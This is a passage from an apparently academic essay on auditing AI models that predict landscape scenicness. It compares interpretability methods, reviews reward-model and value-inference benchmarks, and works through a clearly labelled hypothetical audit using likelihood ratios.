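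Most of the paper concerns choices made by language models, but the researchers also fitted a model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. They found three rankings of whom to spare. The first, with a weight of 59%, placed children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, placed doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, had little in common with the first. A single overall ranking would have hidden the second almost entirely.

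These weights describe comparisons rather than people, because the model draws a new ranking for each choice. A weight of 26% could therefore mean that about a quarter of the participants consistently favoured high status, or that most participants sometimes did. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings, and that correlated errors could look like several rankings.

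An auditor could wrongly reject a good theory of landscape beauty when groups of people have opposing tastes. If one group loves open moorland and another finds it desolate, a model trained on average ratings will give moors middling scores. The auditor might count these scores against a theory that correctly describes the first group. In Kaplan and Herbert's Australian study, members of a wildflower society and students disagreed about dry woodland, which suggests that such groups exist.

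Groups of raters with different tastes would be difficult to find in ScenicOrNot. The published votes make it possible to list the photographs with the largest standard deviation as "most contentious", as a visitor to mySociety's site suggested in 2009. But with about seven votes per photograph, a few careless votes can make a photograph look contentious. The file also does not show which votes came from the same person, so researchers cannot check whether the people who dislike moors are the ones who like woods. A new survey that recorded an anonymous number for each rater would let researchers fit a separate ranking for each group and compare it with the theories.

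## Reading what a landscape model responds to

The third premise of the argument for a theory audit is that an auditor can tell whether a model's scores depend on the properties that theories use, such as refuge, mystery and naturalness. Since 2017, researchers using the ScenicOrNot ratings have tried three ways to do this. They have related scores to the contents of photographs, built networks that must identify those contents before scoring the photograph, and matched photographs to written descriptions.

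### Relating scores to the contents of photographs

The simplest method, which Seresinhe and colleagues used for their elastic net, is to fit a regression that predicts the scores from ready-made detectors' probabilities for named features, and then read off the weights. If "trees" has a weight of 0.5, the regression predicts a score half a point higher for a photograph with a tree probability of 1 than for one with a probability of 0, if all the other listed features are the same.

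In the elastic net, castles, cottages and viaducts raised the predicted score, as did valleys and coasts, while athletic fields and other grass lowered it. The ratings don't follow a simple rule that more nature is better. The team suggests that photographs full of flat grass lack the trees and hills that people like, and notes that castles may have done so well partly because the feature list had no categories for modern architecture. The regression could give weight only to features on that list, which did not include refuge or mystery.

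The results for openness are harder to interpret. The team took the negative weights on "no horizon" and "open area" to fit Appleton's theory, but a positive weight on "open area" would have fitted it too, because open ground offers prospect. The features also overlap, so the regression's weight on "open area" describes only the openness that the features for grass and athletic fields leave unexplained.

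Another problem is that the team fitted these weights to the volunteers' ratings, not to the predictions of their more accurate neural network. The weights help to explain the ratings, but the network may rely on other features. An auditor could fit the same regression to the network's predictions, but the regression would reproduce only part of the network's behaviour, and the part it misses could include an artifact.

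Detector names can also mislead. Havinga, Marcos and colleagues (2021), in *Social media and deep learning capture the aesthetic quality of the landscape*, averaged detector outputs over the Flickr photographs in each 5-kilometre grid square and used the averages to help predict the square's scenicness. In their example square, the highest-scoring scene types were "lagoon", "tundra" and "islet". Britain has hardly any tundra, so the detector was probably responding to treeless moorland. Han's American students rated tundra among the most beautiful biomes, but a high weight on this detector would not show that British raters agree with them.

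Researchers can avoid photographic detectors by using maps of land cover. Levering divided Great Britain into squares 1.6 kilometres across and recorded whether each contained built-up land, farmland, forest or other natural land, wetland, and water. A linear formula using only these five yes-or-no facts predicted the squares' average ScenicOrNot scores with a Kendall correlation of 0.417. A neural network using satellite images of the squares did only slightly better, at 0.452. Land cover is a reasonable measure of naturalness, but not of refuge or mystery, which depend on where the observer stands.

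### Concept bottlenecks

A network with a concept bottleneck first estimates a fixed list of named concepts, then computes the score from those estimates alone. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, built one for ScenicOrNot with 33 concepts. It learned to detect the concepts from SUN Attributes, a separate collection of labelled photographs, and to score them from the ScenicOrNot ratings. The network mapped where each concept appeared in the picture, multiplied each map by a learned weight for every position, and added up the results, so water in the foreground could count for more than water in the distance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.607 with the ratings, compared with 0.640 for a similar network without the bottleneck.

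Each concept contributes separately in that design, so a road has the same effect in a city as on a mountain pass. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* describes a successor that combines concepts into groups. If $a_j$ is the estimated probability that a photograph shows attribute $j$, the strength of group $i$ is

$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}},$$

where the weights $G_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1 within each group. Suppose a group gives equal weight to "rugged" and "snow". If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the group's strength is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. If there is no snow, the strength is 0 however rugged the scene, so the formula works roughly like the word "and". The predicted score starts at 4.43, the average in the training data. Each of the few most influential groups then adds or subtracts points in proportion to its strength.

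After training, only nine groups had much effect, and they used 27 of the 102 available attributes. With at most five groups per photograph, the network reached a correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary network. Groups of wilderness attributes mostly added points and groups of man-made ones mostly subtracted them.

The design makes some mistakes easy to diagnose. Volunteers gave a photograph of a boat an average of 7.17, but the network detected transport and man-made objects, so it scored the photograph low. Volunteers gave only 2.11 to a scene with graffiti and a narrow view, which the network scored high because it looked rugged and suitable for climbing. The attributes did not capture the graffiti or the narrow view. The ordinary network made similar mistakes, predicting 3.66 and 6.65, but its scores came with no breakdown.

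The researchers compared the two networks on 1.7 million Flickr photographs. Nobody had rated these photographs, so they averaged each network's predictions within each cell of a map grid and compared them with the ScenicOrNot averages for the same cells. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, the correlation was 0.621 for the bottleneck network and 0.624 for the ordinary one. On two finer grids, all the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40. The ordinary network's lead almost disappeared, which raised the suspicion of over-fitting. But Flickr and ScenicOrNot photographs from the same cell often show different things, which lowers both correlations and could hide a real difference between the networks.

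Levering built a bottleneck for satellite images, with the five types of land cover as its concepts. A wood near a city and a wood in the Highlands have the same land cover but may differ in beauty, so the network could divide each type into as many as three subtypes. The predicted score is

$$\hat{s} = 4.65 + \sum_{c,m} r_{cm} w_{cm},$$

where $r_{cm}$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the network detects subtype $m$ of land cover $c$, and $w_{cm}$ is the subtype's weight. After training, the network used one or two subtypes of each land cover. The table shows some of the more detailed kinds of land that each subtype detected most reliably.

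| Land cover | Kinds of land most reliably detected | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up | Continuous urban areas, urban green space | −0.94 |
| Farmland, lower subtype | Agro-forestry, fruit trees | −1.08 |
| Farmland, higher subtype | Mixed forest, farmland with natural areas | +0.07 |
| Forest and natural, lower subtype | Coniferous forest, woodland turning to scrub | −0.17 |
| Forest and natural, higher subtype | Bare rock, sparse vegetation, burnt land | +1.39 |
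| Wetland, lower subtype | Inland marshes, intertidal flats | −0.68 |
| Wetland, higher subtype | Peat bogs, sparse vegetation | +1.18 |
| Water, lower subtype | Beaches and dunes, estuaries | +0.11 |
| Water, higher subtype | Open sea, coastal lagoons | +1.19 |

A coastal square with bare rock and open sea, both fully detected, would score 4.65 + 1.39 + 1.19 = 7.23. The correlation between the network's predictions and the ratings was 0.456, about the same as without the bottleneck.

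Levering takes the higher weights for land with few trees as support for earlier findings that people prefer natural areas with an open canopy. But the network may have learned to recognise a region instead. The highest-scoring subtype includes burnt land, which few people would call beautiful but may occur in the same hills as bare rock and long views. The weights for farmland conflict with a survey in which the British public said they enjoyed the countryside for its beauty, though both results could be right, since someone can love the countryside as a whole and still rate a photograph of a bare field 3 out of 10.

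Satellite images have the advantage that a photographer's framing and the weather on the day can't affect the network's input, but the ratings still come from photographs taken on the ground. If photographers waited for good light in the Highlands, a satellite model would learn to give the Highlands higher scores.

### Matching photographs to descriptions

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, contains one network for images and another for text. The two networks learned from captioned images on the internet to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. A researcher can therefore measure how well any phrase fits any photograph.

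Levering and colleagues first used pairs of contrasting phrases, such as "a photo of an area that is extremely breathtaking" and the same phrase ending in "usual". They measured how well each phrase fit a photo, converted the two measures into shares adding to 1, and rescaled the first phrase's share to a score from 1 to 10. They tried 378 combinations of wording, and the results depended heavily on the exact phrase. They used 25 photographs that volunteers had already rated to choose a good combination.

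An auditor could instead use phrases that describe a theory's concepts, such as "a landscape with somewhere to hide" and "a landscape with nowhere to hide" for refuge. But the auditor would need photographs that people had rated for refuge to find out which wording works, and ScenicOrNot has only ratings of scenicness.

The team's other method, landscape prompt ensembling, collects opinions without showing people a set of photographs to rate. Volunteers imagined British landscapes that they liked or disliked, described them and rated each description from 1 to 10. The team received 45 responses, of which 27 were usable, with 136 descriptions in total. For each volunteer $v$, CLIP gives each description $k$ a share $a_{vk}$ according to how well it fits the photograph compared with that volunteer's other descriptions. The photograph's score is

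$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\sum_k a_{vk}\, r_{vk},$$

where $r_{vk}$ is the volunteer's rating of the description and $V$ is the number of volunteers. Suppose one volunteer rated "misty mountain lake" 9 and "busy highway" 2. If the shares for a photograph are 0.8 and 0.2, that volunteer's contribution is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

The scores from the 18 volunteers who wrote at least two descriptions had a correlation of 0.485 with the ScenicOrNot ratings. Pooling all the descriptions instead of averaging by volunteer gave only 0.390, perhaps because one person's unusual rating could then determine a photograph's score. The 0.485 is impressive for so few volunteers, only 57% of whom had ever visited the United Kingdom. It suggests that much of what the ratings share concerns kinds of place that people can name from memory. However, the method measures the volunteers' preferences,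 so it doesn't show what an existing model responds to.

In 2025, *TimeSenCLIP* applied the same descriptions to satellite images of 2,411 British sites. The best version, which used image patches of 64 by 64 pixels, reached a correlation of 0.450, compared with 0.465 for CLIP with photographs from the ground. A version that used monthly observations of a single pixel, ten metres across, still reached 0.363. One pixel can't show a distant view, a hiding place or a path disappearing round a bend. A model can therefore rank British landscapes moderately well without access to the properties that Appleton and the Kaplans consider important, so its accuracy is little evidence that it has learned them.

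### General-purpose models and local people

An auditor can also show a general-purpose AI model a picture and ask for a rating with reasons. *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* (Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,967 Google Street View panoramas of Helsinki. Thirteen residents and eleven non-residents, mostly students and university staff, gave 24,349 ratings of visual appeal. GPT-4 rated the same panoramas from 1 to 7 under three prompts. The shortest covered only overall appeal, the second covered separate ratings of physical features such as trees and pavements, and the longest added qualities such as legibility, complexity and coherence, which the Kaplans also use. For the two longer prompts, the researchers averaged the separate ratings.

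Asking GPT-4 about the Kaplans' concepts made little difference to how well its ratings agreed with people's overall. The correlation was at most 0.54 and varied by less than 0.06 between prompts. GPT-4 scored green suburbs higher than people did and the dense city centre lower, perhaps because people valued the centre's historic buildings and street life. These differences clustered by area about three times as strongly with the longer prompts as with the simple one.

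The researchers also report no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's ratings and people's. This is poor evidence of agreement, because their tests mainly detect a difference in typical level, and the researchers had already brought both sets of ratings to an average of zero by subtracting each rater's own average.

The disagreements were sharper in Łódź, Poland. In *Assessing Greenspace Attractiveness with ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Malekzadeh, Biernacka and colleagues, 2025), interviewers asked 407 residents to name attractive and unattractive green spaces near their homes and give up to three reasons. Residents named formal spaces, such as parks, and informal ones, such as meadows and wasteland. Three AI models judged the same places from up to ten Street View images of each place. The table converts the published rates of agreement into the share of places that each model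 called attractive.

| Residents' judgement | Number of places | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, attractive | 210 | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Formal, unattractive | 44 | 80% | 86% | 75% |
| Informal, attractive | 36 | 19% | 36% | 19% |
| Informal, unattractive | 72 | 17% | 26% | 15% |

Each model called most parks attractive and most informal spaces unattractive, whatever residents thought of them. Calling every formal space attractive and every informal one unattractive, without looking at the pictures, would have matched residents' judgements on 282 of 362 places (78%). The models matched them on about 73%. Their 90% agreement on attractive parks is therefore weak evidence that they had recognised what residents liked. Prompting the models to take on a particular resident's age, education and other characteristics made almost no difference.

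The models also gave different reasons from residents, who often mentioned safety, especially for places they disliked. The models hardly ever did, and instead gave reasons such as greenery, appearance and footpaths. The images may explain part of this, since residents know which parks are frightening at night and a daytime picture from the street doesn't show it. The study also defined an attractive place as one where people willingly spend time. People may avoid a beautiful park because it is unsafe, so leaving out safety is not necessarily a mistake about beauty.

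The models in these two studies are now several generations old, so the results do not show what current ones can do. *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models* uses newer open models, mainly LLaMA 4, to rate greenness, plants and natural light in photographs participants had taken. The researchers asked about each property in a separate prompt, so that one answer could not influence another, and averaged five runs. An auditor could use the same procedure for refuge or mystery, but would have to check the ratings against human judgements of those properties.

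### Three explanations for lakes and mountains

Suppose a bottleneck gives a photograph of a lake below a mountain a score of 7.7, starting from 4.4 and adding 2.0 for the mountain and 1.3 for the water. Suppose regressions and text prompts also show that the model gives higher scores to lakes and mountains. This is about as clear a result as these methods can give, yet evolutionary, cultural and expert accounts can all explain it. The scene has the water and prospect that evolutionary accounts predict people will like, it suits a taste that British raters may have learned, and it would earn points for both landform and water on the Bureau of Land Management's form.

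The explanations differ in details that the breakdown leaves out. For Appleton, it matters whether an observer could see far from this spot or the mountain blocks the view, and on the cultural account, whether the scene resembles pictures the raters grew up with. An assessor using the form would consider how rare such a lake is in the region. The breakdown could show "2.0 for the mountain" in every case, so the auditor would know what the model favours but not which theory it fits.

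### Properties that depend on arrangement

Detectors are fairly good at finding things a person can point to, such as lakes, castles and car parks. Mystery and refuge, however, depend on how the parts of a scene relate to each other and to the observer. A straight path through a wood and a path that curves out of sight behind the trees would both score high for "path" and "trees", but only the second has much mystery in the Kaplans' sense. Similarly, whether a thicket is a refuge or an obstacle depends on whether a person could get into it and look out.

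The two bottlenecks for photographs each capture part of the information needed to recognise such properties. Marcos's 2019 network uses the position of each concept but adds up the concepts separately. The 2020 network responds to combinations of concepts but averages away their positions first. To recognise mystery, a network would need both positions and combinations, because the path has to disappear behind the trees. An ordinary neural network could learn this from the ratings, but its output would not show that it had.

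Researchers have had some success with relational properties when they controlled the images themselves. *Modeling the Visual Landscape*, a review, describes a study that altered the complexity of simulated Alpine scenes and found that people liked organised complexity best. To compare a model's responses with these human preferences, an auditor would need a measure of organised complexity that also worked on ordinary photographs.

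For now, the third premise is fairly secure for naturalness and water. It is doubtful for openness, because the available measures don't distinguish a long view from empty ground, and it is weakest for mystery and refuge. An auditor could ask several people to judge these properties in a few hundred photographs, then check whether the model's scores rise with their judgements.

### Correlation with a concept and use of it

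Even a strong correlation with those judgements would not show that the model uses the concept. If mysterious paths occur mainly in old woodland, a model that gives higher scores to scenes with old trees would also give higher scores to scenes with more mystery, even if the paths themselves had no effect. Xin's distinction between an artifact that is present in the data and one that a model uses also applies to the concepts of a theory.

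A concept bottleneck may not solve this problem. The score depends only on the named concepts, but the number labelled "climbing" may carry information about something else. When Marcos and colleagues kept their detectors fixed and learned only the scoring from the ratings, the correlation was 0.496. When they let the ratings adjust the detectors too, it rose to 0.607. The detectors may have become better at recognising the concepts in British photographs, and their accuracy on the separate labelled collection did improve. But they may also have begun to respond to anything that makes a British photograph look scenic. To check the detectors on ScenicOrNot, the team had four people label 90 of its photographs, which is a small number for 33 concepts.

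Levering found a similar sign that land-cover estimates can contain extra information. A satellite network with one weight per type of land cover reached a correlation of 0.435, higher than the 0.417 of the formula that used the true land-cover labels. Levering suspects that training on the ratings subtly altered the land-cover estimates in ways that helped predict scenicness. The estimates may also have reflected how much of each land cover a square contained, which yes-or-no labels leave out. Under either explanation, the network's value for "water" would depend on more than whether water was present.

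A general-purpose model's explanation of its judgment is not direct evidence of which features it used. When GPT-4o calls a park attractive and lists "trees" as a reason, the list is another output of the model, and the trees may have had little to do with the judgment. To show that a model responds to refuge, an auditor has to vary the refuge in a scene, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

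## Building tests on which the theories disagree

To tell which theory a model's scores fit, an auditor needs landscapes on which the theories disagree. Evolutionary accounts, the cultural account and expert rules all predict a high score for a lake below a mountain, so that scene can't be used to distinguish them. To use the first premise, that domain theories make different predictions about preference, the auditor must find those disagreements and make pictures that isolate them.

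### Why shared predictions test nothing

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose an evolutionary account and a cultural account both give a probability of 0.95 that a model will score a lake above a car park. If the model does so, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the result gives the auditor no reason to favour either account. The combined ratio would still be 1 after a thousand more such comparisons.

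A discriminating test is one on which rival theories, or a theory and an artifact, predict different results. For example, a theory of habitat choice predicts that people will prefer healthy trees to dying ones, whereas a cultural account based on a taste for the picturesque may predict the reverse. If the habitat theory gives a probability of 0.3 that a model will score the dying tree higher, and the cultural account gives 0.6, a higher score for the dying tree favours the cultural account by 2 to 1.

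Computer scientists already look for cases of disagreement when they compare reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses answers that the models judge differently, and some of these cases show that one model favours short answers and another long ones. An auditor could similarly score a large collection of photographs by each theory's criteria and keep the pairs that the theories rank differently. But two ordinary photographs differ in dozens of ways. If one shows a dying tree on a cliff and the other a healthy tree beside a garage, the model's choice between them is weak evidence of how it judges trees.

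### Changing one feature at a time

The remedy is to compare two pictures that differ only in the feature of interest. Researchers who study reward models do the same with text. *Patterning in Practice* describes one such test, RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues published in 2024. A language model rewrites each formatted, detailed answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one makes a grid of nine combinations. In three the styles match, in three the right answer is more elaborate, and in three the wrong answer is. A reward model that judges content should do well in all nine, but one that favours elaborate answers will do badly when the wrong answer is more elaborate. A landscape auditor could make the same grid from a beautiful view and a dull one, each shown in three kinds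 of weather.

The grid includes both directions because a model with the opposite bias could pass a test that covers only one. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The preferences are real, but a model that always picked the shorter answer would get every pair right. Similarly, a model that rewards sunshine would fail a test made up of beautiful views in rain and ugly ones in sunshine, but a model that rewards rain would pass it.

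*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a proposed explanation of a reward model's choice with two changes. To test whether concrete examples raise the score, it adds them to the lower-scoring answer, removes them from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again. An auditor could test refuge the same way, by adding a sheltering thicket to a low-scoring view and removing one from a high-scoring view. If only one change affected the score, refuge might matter only in certain settings.

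### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models infer people's values or only their superficial preferences from the choices people make. They paired a value with a superficial feature in a set of examples, then separated the two.

The researchers used six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition. For the superficial features, they used a language model to generate contrasts, such as formal and informal address, then used crowdworkers' ratings to select 20 that seemed shallow, applied widely and had no obviously better side. They combined the values and features into choices between AI assistants in eight fields, including law, finance and health care.

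In one example, a user keeps choosing legal assistants that avoid harm and give frequent updates over ones that correct past errors and give updates only when necessary. The model receives 5, 20 or 40 such choices and then predicts a new one, in which the update frequencies are swapped. One assistant avoids harm but seldom gives updates, while the other corrects errors and gives updates often. The prediction shows whether the model follows the value (avoiding harm) or the superficial feature (frequent updates).

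The researchers put 12,000 such questions to each of nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. On average, the models followed the value in 30% of cases. Rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, which had the higher rate in three of five comparisons within a model family. The rate depended more on which value was tested, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42%.

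Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried different instructions on a smaller set of questions. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average from 30% to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%.

The written choices seem to express the intended values. Crowdworkers who were told which combinations of value and feature to look for matched them to the right options 98% of the time. Crowdworkers who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. But the researchers did not give people the same task as the models, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' 30%.

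### Examples that support both readings

The user's choices fit "this person wants to avoid harm" and "this person wants frequent updates" equally well. Each example has a likelihood ratio of 1, so forty examples distinguish the two explanations no better than five. The results fit this objection, because the models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. On this view, the benchmark measures what the models assumed before they saw any choices. Their assumption is defensible, since someone who always picks frequent updates may just want frequent updates.

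The same ambiguity affects preference data in general. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that labels show which response people prefer but not why. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited data cannot distinguish the true reward function from wrong alternatives.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call their perfect pairing a worst case, agree that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate. But they reply that the models still mostly followed the superficial feature when an instruction to follow the value removed the ambiguity. This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish why the models failed. They did well on the crowdworkers' tasks, which named the values. They may have failed to work out which value the user's choices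 expressed, even if they would have followed it once they knew.

An earlier experiment with the same design had quite different results. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. They then tested the models on reviews that separated the features, such as positive reviews of restaurants. Both versions generally followed sentiment rather than subject, length or punctuation. When the task was to relate two passages, the older version tended to follow superficial cues such as shared words, while the version trained with human feedback followed the meaning. Language models therefore have no general tendency to prefer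 the superficial feature, and their preference depends on the model and on which features the examples pair.

A landscape model trained only on mountains under blue skies would face the same ambiguity. Testing it on a mountain under a grey sky would be useful to someone who planned to use it under grey skies, but a low score would not show that the model had ignored evidence about mountains. *Style or Content?* (2026) recommends varying how strongly content and style are correlated in the training data to see what a classifier has learned. For landscapes, this would mean adding mountains under grey skies to the training set and checking whether the scores change.

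The nine models in the Deep Value Benchmark are now several generations old. In a later paper, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on values instead of showing them examples in a prompt. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, trained separate copies of four open models on one value each, and tested each copy in situations where two values conflicted. Training on a value consistently made a model follow it more in these situations, which suggests that models can learn a value well enough to apply it to new cases. But the researchers did not deliberately pair each value with a superficial feature, so their result doesn't show which of the two a model would have learned.

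They also found that training a model on one value changed how far it followed others, and that the values' descriptions hardly helped to predict these changes. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. Measures based on the network's internal activity as it applied the values reached 0.45. Two responses that a theory describes in similar words may therefore be unrelated in a model. An auditor who finds that a landscape model rewards prospect shouldn't assume that it also rewards refuge, even though Appleton's theory pairs them.

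### Comparing models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing human comparison, which is its main strength. It tests how reward models and language models used as judges respond to five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote the answers to 100 questions to increase that feature.

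Rewriting can accidentally change other things, such as tone or grammar. The researchers therefore had the language model rewrite each altered answer again, this time to reduce the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Any general effect of rewriting should then appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. Language models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

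Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, because on average people slightly disliked these features while the model gave higher scores to options with more of them.

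The result for lists shows why an audit needs human judgements of the altered versions. Someone who looked only at the reward models would have found strong preferences for both lists and jargon, and might have called both preferences artifacts. If a landscape auditor added a lake to a photograph, the score would probably go up, and the auditor would have to ask the target population to judge both versions to learn whether it should.

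The training data partly explain the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance compared with the models' strong preference. The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Training a model against a feature that people like can make it predict their preferences less accurately. With 100 pairs per feature and three judges per pair, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

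### Setting values against style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity of the Deep Value Benchmark in a different way, by telling the model what the user values. It combines 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm and concise, to create 288 imaginary users. Two trained reward models and four general-purpose language models acting as judges had to choose the answer that each user would prefer. The full benchmark contains 165,888 comparisons.

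When the models received only the relevant facts about a user, the best of them chose correctly more than 99% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under the same conditions. When the models received a full profile of about 200 value statements and four style statements, none chose correctly more than about 75% of the time.

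In the comparisons most relevant to an audit, one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt did not indicate which mattered more. The models chose the answer in the preferred style more often, by an average of 32.83 percentage points and a maximum of 46.6. If every choice counted for one side or the other, the average gap means that they chose style about two-thirds of the time. The models might have missed the relevant value among the 200 value statements, so Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements of each kind and found that the models still chose style more often.

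These models did not have to guess the user's values, so difficulty inferring them can't explain the result. But a user who wants both conservative answers and short ones hasn't said which to give up. Like the Deep Value Benchmark, this comparison measures how much weight models give to style by default, but it doesn't show that this weight is wrong.

*Style over Substance* (2026) used labels to check models that judged which of two descriptions of a person's emotions was better. A simple program given only the length of each description and which AI model had written it scored 65.8 out of 100, while a trained language model that read the text scored 66.5. On pairs in which the usually weaker AI writer had produced the preferred description, trained judges scored only 20 to 42, where guessing would give about 50. The ordinary test hid this failure because such pairs were a minority. A landscape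 auditor could run a similar check by predicting ScenicOrNot ratings from the photographer, the month and the camera alone. If those predictions were nearly as accurate as a neural network's, the network's accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned anything about landscapes.

### A hypothetical audit with nine images

This audit is hypothetical, and its scores and probabilities are invented. The model predicts scenicness and has learned from ScenicOrNot. A company wants to use it across Europe, so the target population is Europeans in general.

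The auditor makes nine images of a virtual landscape, like those of Hägerhäll and colleagues. The land is flat, hilly or mountainous, and the vegetation is sparse, medium or dense. Nothing else varies, so a bluer sky can't explain a higher score. Before showing the images to the model, the auditor writes down what four hypotheses predict.

- **The savanna hypothesis** predicts the highest scores for medium vegetation, which comes closest to grassland with scattered trees. It makes no firm prediction about relief.
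- **Familiarity** predicts the highest score for the image that looks most like the raters' home surroundings. ScenicOrNot's volunteers are anonymous, so the auditor would have to ask similar people which image that is. Suppose most of them picked the flat image with sparse vegetation, which looks like open farmland.
- **The expert rule** is the Bureau of Land Management's form. It gives more points for dramatic landforms, so it predicts higher scores for mountains. It also gives points for variety of vegetation, but all nine images contain the same species, and the form gives none for density.
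- **The artifact** is that British mountains score high. A model that had learned the look of the treeless Scottish Highlands would score bare mountains highly but give wooded ones, which are common elsewhere in Europe, little or no advantage over flat woodland.

The table shows which image each hypothesis expects the model to score higher in four comparisons.

| Comparison | Savanna hypothesis | Familiarity | Expert rule | Artifact |
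|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat land with medium or sparse vegetation | Medium | Sparse | No preference | No prediction |
| Sparse vegetation on mountains or flat land | No firm prediction | Flat | Mountains | Mountains |
| Mountains with medium or sparse vegetation | Medium | Sparse | No preference | Sparse |
| Dense vegetation on mountains or flat land | No firm prediction | Flat | Mountains | Little difference |

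The expert rule and an artifact that favours mountains both rank a bare mountain above a bare plain, so comparing those two images can't separate the rule from the artifact. Adding trees to both images does, because the expert rule still favours the mountain and the artifact no longer does.

Suppose the model gives the nine images these scores.

| | Sparse | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
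| Hilly | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Mountainous | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Replacing flat land with mountains adds 2.6 points when vegetation is sparse, but only 0.6 when it is dense. The expert rule predicts the same gain at every level of vegetation. This 2-point difference is an interaction between relief and vegetation, like the last term in Hägerhäll's formula, and it fits the artifact much better. The scores also count against familiarity, which predicts the highest score for bare, flat land.

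However, a hypothesis not on the list could explain them too. Trees block the view from a mountain, so the model may be rewarding prospect. The auditor could test this by raising the viewpoint above the treetops in all nine images, so that each has an open view. If bare mountains kept their advantage, prospect would be a less likely explanation.

### Seven choices out of nine

A single virtual landscape might produce an odd result because of one badly placed tree. The auditor therefore makes nine different landscapes and asks the same question about each: does the model score the mountain higher with sparse vegetation than with medium vegetation? Suppose the artifact gives a probability of 0.7 that it will, and the savanna hypothesis gives 0.4. If the model scores the bare mountain higher in seven of the nine landscapes, the likelihood ratio is

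$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^{7} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.6}\right)^{2} = 50.3 \times 0.25 \approx 12.6.$$

Each choice of the bare mountain multiplies the ratio by 1.75, and each choice of the wooded one halves it. The result favours the artifact over the savanna hypothesis by about 12.6 to 1. An auditor who had ruled out every other explanation and had thought these two equally likely would now give the artifact a probability of about 93%.

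Now suppose the auditor compares bare mountains with bare plains, and that the artifact and the expert rule both give the mountain a probability of 0.7. If the model chooses the mountain seven times out of nine, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.7}\right)^{7} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.3}\right)^{2} = 1.$$

Any other number of mountains would also give 1. The auditor has done the same amount of work and learned nothing about which of these two hypotheses is right.

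The figure of 12.6 would fall to only 3.6 if the model had chosen six bare mountains instead of seven. It also depends on probabilities that the theories don't supply. Orians predicted that people would like scattered trees, but not how often a model would prefer them. The auditor has to estimate these probabilities, preferably from experiments with people, and should publish them before the test along with the results for other plausible values. The expert rule favours neither mountain, so it gives the bare one a probability of 0.5. Against that rule, the same seven choices favour the artifact by only 3.8 to 1.

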